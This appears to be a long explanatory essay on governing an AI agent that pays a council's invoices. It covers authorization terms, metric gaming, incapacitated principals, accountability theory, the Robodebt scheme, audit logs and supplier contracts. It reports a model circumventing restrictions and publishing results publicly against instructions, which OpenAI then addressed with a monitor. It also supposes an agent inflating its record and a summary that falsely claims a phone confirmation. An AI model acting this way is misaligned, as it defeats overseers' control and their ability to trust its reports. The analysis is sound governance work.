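where ⊆ means "lie within". It assumes that every action passes through a monitor the agent can't alter, and that a request reveals everything the action will do. The second assumption would fail if the bank's payment function also saved the supplier's new account number for future use.

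### Fixed terms and renewal

A fixed term is much simpler than continuous authorization. The grant ends after six months, and the committee has to decide whether to renew it. But if the agent becomes unreliable at a random point in the term, it will work for another three months on average before the renewal date and make about 6,250 payments, whereas continuous authorization could respond the same day.

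Continuous authorization has the opposite weakness, because nobody ever has to ask whether the council still wants the agent. Good test results could keep the agent at $5,000 for years after the council decided to move its payments to a shared office. Bucci and colleagues argue that authority should end when its justification does, whatever its planned length. They treat a fixed term as a practical way to limit how long an outdated grant can do damage.

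The council can use both. The ceiling should expire after six months unless the committee renews it. Below the ceiling, the system can reduce the agent's authority automatically, but a person must approve any increase. Authority recovers more slowly than in Shajari's scheme, but a mistaken increase could harm the council much more than a mistaken reduction, which takes up some of a clerk's time.

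### Gaming, instability and hidden choices

When a measure determines an agent's authority, someone has a reason to influence it. An agent could keep its record clean by passing every difficult invoice to a clerk. A fraudster could send small, honest invoices until the agent's limit rose, then send a large false one. Zhang and Zhang would let an agent's own results help determine how much of its authority is active, but never let them raise the ceiling. For a tighter guarantee, they require evidence that the agent can't produce itself, such as an outside evaluator's report or a person's signature.

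Managers can distort the record too. An agent that gets one payment in 100 wrong has a 5% chance of completing a batch of 300 without an error. But if the council keeps starting new batches until one is error-free, the chance of getting at least one within 20 batches is 63%. To prevent this, the promotion gate has to specify in advance which payments will count.

Permissions can also fluctuate by chance. Suppose the council cuts the agent's limit whenever a batch of 300 payments contains three or more errors. An agent with a steady error rate of 0.5% would average 1.5 errors a batch, but by chance 19% of its batches would contain at least three. The limit would fall about once every three weeks even though the error rate had not changed, and the clerks would have to keep checking what the agent was allowed to do. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to detect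 a real fault. The council could instead investigate when a batch contains three errors and cut the limit automatically only when it contains five or more.

The hardest problem is that setting a threshold looks like a technical task but is also a decision about authority. Shajari notes that two principals with the same evidence can reach different levels of authority because their policies differ. If a technician changes "an audit less than three months old" to "less than a year old", the agent may keep its $5,000 limit for nine more months without an audit. Somebody also has to decide whether a late payment counts as an error. The committee should approve these rules with the grant, and changing them should require at least as much authority as changing the limit itself.

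### How OpenAI withdrew and restored access

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company reduced an AI system's access and then restored part of it. OpenAI had given some staff limited use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model sometimes got around restrictions that had made earlier models stop and return to the user. In one case, it posted results on a public website after being told to share them only on an internal channel. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured this behaviour, and the company paused access.

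The developer then built new tests from the failures. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions instead of each action alone. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

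OpenAI didn't assume that the model's earlier approval still held, and it collected new evidence before restoring access. But the account gives no detection rates, and OpenAI judged the severity of the misses itself. Tests built from past failures are also best at catching those same failures. As evidence, a few quiet weeks have the same limits as 300 clean payments, especially for behaviour the monitor might not recognise. Restoring only limited access was therefore sensible.

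### When the principal can't act

So far, the council could change the grant whenever it wanted. But an agent that works for one person may lose its principal. Suppose a retired teacher uses an agent to pay her household bills. If she falls seriously ill, the agent will keep following her last instructions until something stops it.

Bucci and colleagues argue that a system should check whether the person behind a grant can still direct or withdraw it, which they call "subject agency state". They define five states:

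| State | What happens to the agent's authority | The teacher's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Her current instructions govern | It pays her bills and accepts new instructions |
| Temporarily unavailable | Her earlier instructions continue | She is on a long flight, and it pays the usual bills |
| Impaired | It may do only what she authorised in advance for this state, and new instructions wait | She is confused after an operation; it pays for electricity but holds a request to send $3,000 to a stranger |
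| Unresponsive | Authority passes to a person she chose beforehand | Her daughter takes over |
| Permanently incapacitated | A qualified person confirms the incapacity, and a legal arrangement takes effect | Her daughter acts under a durable power of attorney, which remains in force after the teacher loses capacity, and follows her recorded wishes |

This fills a gap, because nobody can tell from a valid login whether its owner is well. It is hard to decide which state someone is in. Bucci and colleagues suggest using signs such as responsiveness and departures from usual behaviour, but a healthy woman who suddenly spends her savings on a camper van is also behaving unusually. A system that classed her as impaired would take away control of her own money. Bucci and colleagues acknowledge that the law has not settled who should have the authority to make this judgement.

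The proposal would also let the system transfer authority to the chosen person automatically when the owner stops responding. That helps if nobody is there to make the decision, but it gives a dishonest relative a reason to make the owner seem unreachable. An agent that handles money would be safer if it delayed unusual payments when the owner went silent or behaved oddly, and if someone outside the family had to confirm any transfer of control.

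The council's position is easier because the head of finance owns the grant only on its behalf, so the council is still the principal if she leaves. Closing her account will stop the agent if its access depends on hers. Otherwise the agent could keep running for months with nobody responsible for it. Bucci and colleagues apply their test to every person in a chain of delegation, so the same problem arises if the payments clerk goes on long-term sick leave.

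The grant should therefore name a post and a deputy, not just a person. If both posts are empty for five working days, the limit could fall to $500, and after 20 days the agent could go back to preparing payments for a clerk. A new head of finance should review the grant within a month and approve it again, including any exceptions her predecessor made for particular suppliers.

The council should also plan for the day the grant expires. If the committee forgets to renew it, about $120,000 of invoices will go unpaid each day, so the owner needs a reminder at least a month ahead. The committee may instead decide to retire the agent, for which the World Economic Forum recommends removing its credentials and tool access, closing any automated routes it used, and handing its tasks to a person or a successor system. For the council, these steps must cover the payroll access left over from March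 and the mailbox where suppliers will keep sending questions.

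## Who is accountable for an outcome reached through many automated steps?

Suppose a fraudster emails the council in the joiner's name, gives a new bank account and claims that the council has already confirmed the change by phone. The payment agent isn't allowed to change bank details, so it passes the request to the senior payments clerk. It writes "change confirmed by phone" in its summary, although no such call took place. It is the Monday after a long holiday, and the clerk has 80 requests waiting. She approves this one in 40 seconds, and the agent pays the joiner's $4,800 invoice into the fraudster's account.

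The law will probably treat the payment as the council's own act, and the council still owes the joiner his money. But someone also has to explain what happened and stop it from happening again. Five parties contributed:

| Party | What it did | Its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained a model that sometimes reports a claim in an email as a checked fact | Its documentation warned of this |
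| Software vendor | Designed an approval screen that shows the agent's summary and puts the email behind a link | The council tried the screen and accepted it |
| Configuring team | Turned off a two-day wait before the first payment to a new account | Suppliers had complained about delays |
| Head of finance, who holds the budget | Cut the payments team from three clerks to one | The committee expected the agent to save money |
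| Clerk | Approved the change without phoning the joiner | She was overloaded, and the summary told her the call had taken place |

When the council looks for someone to hold responsible, it could wrongly decide that each party did too little to answer for the whole loss, or that nobody could have foreseen the error. It could also wrongly blame the clerk because her name is on the approval.

### Many hands

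The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced the phrase "the problem of many hands" in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He argued that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to tell which of them is responsible for it. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he adds that people in this position are less likely to see their own part in the harm, and others are less likely to hold them responsible for it.

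Calculating each party's share of the loss doesn't help much in deciding who is accountable. If any one of the five parties could have prevented the $4,800 loss by acting differently, each is responsible for all of it, and their shares add up to $24,000, five times what the council lost. Dividing the loss equally gives $960 each, but that treats the clerk's 40 seconds as equal to the decision to cut two jobs.

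The council could avoid the problem by accepting responsibility as an institution and naming nobody. Thompson doesn't object to penalising organisations, but he objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because everyone in it is then equally to blame or equally excused, whatever they did, and because individual officials still have to carry out any reforms.

He thinks investigators can more easily hold individuals responsible if they describe the failure precisely. No one person caused "a loss through automated payments", but somebody turned off the two-day wait, and somebody either approved that or failed to notice. Officials also can't plead ignorance just because they didn't foresee the exact event, since some failures are common enough that a competent official should guard against them. Requests to change bank details are a standard form of fraud, so the head of finance could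 have predicted that a lone clerk with 80 requests would miss one, even though she could not have predicted this particular email.

Thompson accepts that the harm from a large disaster may exceed what individuals can fairly answer for. He therefore wants an independent investigation to separate personal mistakes from defects in the organisation. Named overseers would then be responsible for monitoring and correcting those defects, so it would be clear who should answer if the organisation failed in the same way again.

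Thompson's example of how not to investigate is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately assigned no individual blame. It diagnosed a "failure of imagination" and reported that "information was not shared". Thompson objects on practical grounds that reformers can't tell which jobs to redesign unless they know who failed to share what, and why. A council report that found only that "controls were not followed" would be useless for the same reason.

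### Errors that nobody could foresee

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that the usual way of dividing responsibility between a machine's operator and its manufacturer fails for machines that keep learning after they are sold. People are usually considered responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do. The operator is therefore responsible when the machine works as the manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.

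Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. The building's owner had no control over it. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which nobody has enough control over the machine to be justly held responsible for what it does.

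The developer had documented errors like the false summary, and the council could have tested for them with a few invented emails. Neither could have predicted the exact sentence, but that is no excuse when the kind of error is well known. A real gap requires a kind of failure that no reasonable test or warning would have revealed. That is more likely if the agent stores its own rules from suppliers' emails, because it then comes to resemble the lift.

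Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together for most of his argument, but they need separating in this case. He notes that society already spreads the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance. The council could likewise repay the joiner from an insurance policy without finding anyone at fault, but there might still be nobody to explain to him why the council had paid a stranger.

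### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more about blame falling on the wrong person than on no one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its builders. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

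One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that this account leaves out the designers of the control room and the managers who had put up with a troublesome filter for weeks.

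She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had also criticised Uber's safety management, but prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

The council's clerk is in a similar position. An inquiry that starts from the payment record will reach her first, because hers is the only human name on it. She did make a mistake, since phoning the joiner would have exposed the fraud. But 80 careful reviews at six minutes each take eight hours, and she did not choose the workload or design the screen. Accident investigators sometimes ask whether another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same. If so, disciplining her will not prevent the next fraud.

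### Tracing an outcome to a person

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory of meaningful human control under which a system must respond to the relevant human reasons and its behaviour must be traceable to a suitable person. The tracing condition, which an institution can check before anything goes wrong, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

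The same person has to meet both requirements, and in the joiner's case nobody does. The developer's engineers understand the model, but they have never heard of the joiner and would be surprised to have to answer to him. The head of finance knows that she answers for the council's payments, but nobody told her that the agent can treat a claim as a fact.

The council could have corrected this by showing the head of finance the agent's known failures before she signed the grant, and by testing whether she could recognise them. Even then, tracing is a fairly weak requirement, because one informed person satisfies it. That person may fully understand the danger but be unable to reduce it without the money to hire a second clerk.

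### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues' method of overseeing an agent relies on setting its agenda in advance. They pair it with a theory of responsibility they call strict moral answerability, based on work by Maximilian Kiener, a member of the group. Under this theory, whoever sets the agenda must answer for harm that their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. The term "strict" comes from criminal law, where a strict offence requires no intention or negligence.

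Answering in this sense means giving reasons, which is separate from accepting blame. The head of finance can justify to the joiner the decision to drop the two-day wait, perhaps because small suppliers needed their money. She can offer the excuse that the safeguards had a gap she could not reasonably have known about. She can argue that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. Or she can acknowledge the failure and apologise. She is open to blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. The joiner is entitled to ask because the agenda was supposed to protect his interests, even if no engineer can reconstruct why the model wrote "confirmed".

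The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that people can be answerable for harm they had no chance to foresee. Kiener replies that the person had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. This is persuasive for bank fraud, but much depends on how broadly one describes the type. The head of finance had years to take precautions against "money reaching the wrong person", but she may have had no chance to take them against "a summary that invents a phone call", which would again leave a gap in responsibility.

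Under this theory, the provider of the system can also be fully answerable, for instance if the agent ignored a clear rule that the council had set. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that holding one party more responsible makes the others less so. The $24,000 total was therefore wrong only as arithmetic. Five parties can each owe the joiner a full explanation, but he should receive $4,800 only once.

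### The objection from moral luck

Suppose two councils adopt identical grants of authority, and both drop the two-day wait. The fraudster happens to email only one of them. The head of finance there has to answer to an angry supplier, while her counterpart at the other council does not. The two made the same decision, so it seems unfair that chance should determine which of them has to account for it.

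Baum and colleagues reply that luck doesn't decide whether a principal is answerable, because each principal answers for whatever their agent does, good or bad. Luck can affect how well that answer turns out, but the distinction between a poor agenda and a blameless failure to anticipate should protect the unlucky principal, since a reasonable precaution is still reasonable if it fails. They concede that their theory relocates luck without removing it, and they regard some exposure to luck as part of accepting a role.

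The reply addresses unfair blame but does less about unequal scrutiny. Because no fraud occurred at the lucky council, nobody asks it to explain its settings, and it may keep bad ones for years. Auditors could reduce this difference by examining grants at councils where nothing has gone wrong.

A more serious worry is that the person who answers for an outcome may face few consequences. Thompson observes that this is typical of political leaders who "take responsibility", and that the search for other responsible people often ends there. If the head of finance apologises and nobody then looks at the vendor's screen, applying the theory will have protected the vendor. The theory, like the rest of Baum and colleagues' account, covers only individual principals, but here a committee approved the grant and several officials shaped it. The theory also leaves open who should pay compensation.

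### Robodebt

It took years to establish who was responsible for Australia's Robodebt scheme, even though it used no machine learning and its output was predictable. From 2015 to November 2019, the government used the scheme to demand repayments from people who had received welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how this happened. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

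A person's benefit for each fortnight depended on their income in that fortnight, but the scheme automatically checked incomes against tax office figures that covered a whole year. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. For example, a student who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing, had an annual income of $26,000. The system assumed she had earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and claimed back money she had been entitled to.

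Previously, a compliance officer would investigate a mismatch and contact the people involved. The Robodebt Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" under the automated version (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). Recipients had to disprove the debts themselves, which could require payslips from years earlier. The letters did not explain the basis of the debt (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2023), so people could hardly tell whether it was wrong. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*.

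Some officials had known of the legal problem from the start. Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's account, traces this to legal advice that the social services department received in 2014. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 still stated that the scheme needed no new legislation. In 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled against debts based on averaging, but the government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In 2018, an outside law firm's draft advice was that the practice was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that Holmes accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the illegality.

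When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people. (Other counts differ, and Information Age gives 526,000.)

Responsibility was hard to assign partly because the work was divided. One department was responsible for the legislation, another ran the scheme, the tax office supplied the data, and ministers took the proposal to cabinet. Each could treat the legality of averaging as a matter for someone else to settle. The Royal Commission examined the government's lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not".

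Holmes recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal action in a sealed chapter. In September 2024, ten years after the first legal advice, the Australian Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. The national anti-corruption body declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

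The Robodebt system followed coded rules that stayed the same until somebody changed them, as the Commission found in a passage quoted by iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Anyone could have reproduced its mistake by hand, so Matthias's responsibility gap does not explain what happened. Thompson's problem of many hands fits much better, but not completely, because some of the people involved understood what was wrong and concealed it. A clearer list of duties would not have stopped them, so an institution also needs someone outside the process who can obtain the documents.

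### An owner with a name

In 2025, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether "holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches". The review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that 69% agreed and 25% disagreed. The opinions of these invited academics and practitioners are not evidence that any method works.

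Those who agreed pointed to speed, scale and opacity. Managers built their procedures for people, who work slowly enough for others to follow and know many unwritten rules. Those who disagreed replied that managers already delegate to employees whose thinking they cannot predict. Amit Shah of the software company Instalily.ai called the demand for new models a way to avoid "naming a single accountable human". Several panellists also objected to the wording because software can't be accountable.

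The disagreement is smaller than the percentages suggest, because a council needs both new techniques, such as automatic limits on running totals, and one person who answers for the whole process.

IMDA's framework includes an example from the accounting firm PwC in Singapore, which uses agents to draft parts of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for the application and for making sure that people oversee it properly. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. The example shows that one owner can be accountable for work divided among several teams, but it comes from PwC itself and doesn't test what happens when a report goes wrong.

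In the council, the head of finance is accountable for the payment process. That is fair to her only if she can stop the agent, restore the two-day wait, hire another clerk and demand information from the vendor. Without those powers, she would take the blame for failures she could not prevent.

The person who runs the payment process should not also judge whether it is sound. The finance committee grants the authority, and an internal auditor who reports to somebody else checks the process. The auditor needs to see the original emails and the settings, because a summary prepared by the finance office could leave out the same things that officials hid in Robodebt. Thompson wants new offices for this kind of oversight, since a duty added to an existing job description is easy to neglect. He admits that this involves more people. For a council with one payment agent, reserving a few days of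 an auditor's time each month is probably enough.

### What a log must contain

A payment record with a time, an amount and an account number would not help the auditor much. To reconstruct the fraud, she would need something like this:

| Entry | The joiner's payment |
|---|---|
| Action | $4,800 to a new account, Monday at 11:42 |
| System | The agent's identity, and the versions of its model, software and instructions |
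| Grant | The committee's grant, the version in force, and its owner |
| Evidence | The invoice, the order and the fraudster's email, as they stood that morning |
| Checks | The result of each rule, and the missing two-day wait, with who turned it off, when and on whose approval |
| Human decision | The clerk's name, exactly what her screen showed, and her 40 seconds |
| Unverified claims | The phone call |
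| Aftermath | When the council discovered the fraud, when it told the joiner, and what it did to recover the money |

Each entry should include a reference linking it to the others, including entries for actions a second agent takes under sub-delegated authority. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, notes that attackers have long exploited logs that record events but not their context. He also wants organisations to keep what they don't know visible, and the line for unverified claims serves that purpose. If the clerk had seen that line on her screen, she might have phoned to check.

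The incident record needs a separate date for each stage, because a single entry for "incident closed" would hide where delays occurred. Suppose the agent pays the fraudster on 2 June, the joiner complains on 2 July, and on 20 July the council tells him what happened. The 30 days before his complaint suggest that the council had no check of its own for misdirected payments, and the 18 days after it suggest that somebody knew and didn't tell him.

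More data does not always help an auditor. Baum and colleagues reject a system that produces a million machine-readable justifications if no person can read them. The auditor should be able to find, for example, every payment to a new account in the past year without opening 25,000 files.

To assign responsibility, an investigator has to read the log alongside job descriptions, budgets and contracts, because responsibility depends on what people ought to have done and had the power to do. Even a complete log can show that the configuring team turned off the two-day wait on 3 March, but whether the team had the right to do so depends on the grant. The log can also record that the clerk took 40 seconds, but not how long the council had led her to believe she should take. An agent's approval is an especially poor guide to responsibility because, as Dykstra points out, it makes nobody responsible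 unless the organisation has arranged for it to.

Important decisions may also be made outside the system. The budget meeting that cut two clerks will not appear in any payment log. In Robodebt, the decisive documents were legal opinions and briefings, and the Commission recommended that agencies be required to record any decision to leave legal advice in draft, and their reasons. The council should keep a short register of decisions about safeguards and staffing that names who made each one and gives the reason.

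### Complaint and repair

The joiner may be the first to discover the fraud, so the council depends on his complaint and owes him a response. Like any supplier with an objection, he should be able to reach a person who had no part in the decision, and he needs an explanation in plain language. The council should pay him straight away and argue with the bank and the vendor afterwards, because he has no part in that dispute. The Royal Commission similarly recommended that agencies generally not pursue a welfare debt while the person is contesting it.

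The council should then look for other victims. Otherwise the error can continue, as it did under Robodebt, when the tribunal could cancel one person's debt while the system made the same mistake with thousands of others. The Commission recommended that departments identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and report them to senior officials. For the payment agent, the council should send each complaint it upholds to the head of finance, who must check every change of bank details approved since 3 March.

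Correcting harm late is expensive. In September 2025 the Australian government agreed to pay victims of Robodebt a further A$475 million in compensation. According to BTW Media, the government's March 2026 update still listed preventive work on auditing and on a framework for automated decisions as ongoing. The legal scholar Terry Carney, who ruled against the scheme as a tribunal member in 2017, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such harm.

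### Contracts along the supply chain

The council can give orders to its clerk and its technicians, but it can influence the vendor only through a contract, and it probably has no contract with the model developer. IMDA advises organisations to agree with their suppliers on who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to ask for features such as logs of the agent's tool calls. If a supplier refuses, IMDA suggests giving the agent less access or choosing another product.

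For the payment agent, the contract should require the vendor to pass on the developer's warnings, give notice before it changes the model or the approval screen, and hand over its logs within a few days of an incident. The vendor can keep these promises only if its own contract with the developer gives it the same rights, so the council should check that it does. If the developer never agreed to keep records, the vendor may be unable to supply them.

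The contract should also divide the losses. Vendors often limit their liability to the fees paid in a year. Under such a limit, if the council pays $30,000 a year and a software fault causes $240,000 in wrong payments that nobody can recover, the vendor owes at most $30,000 and the council bears at least $210,000. The head of finance should know how much the council could lose before she agrees to own the process.
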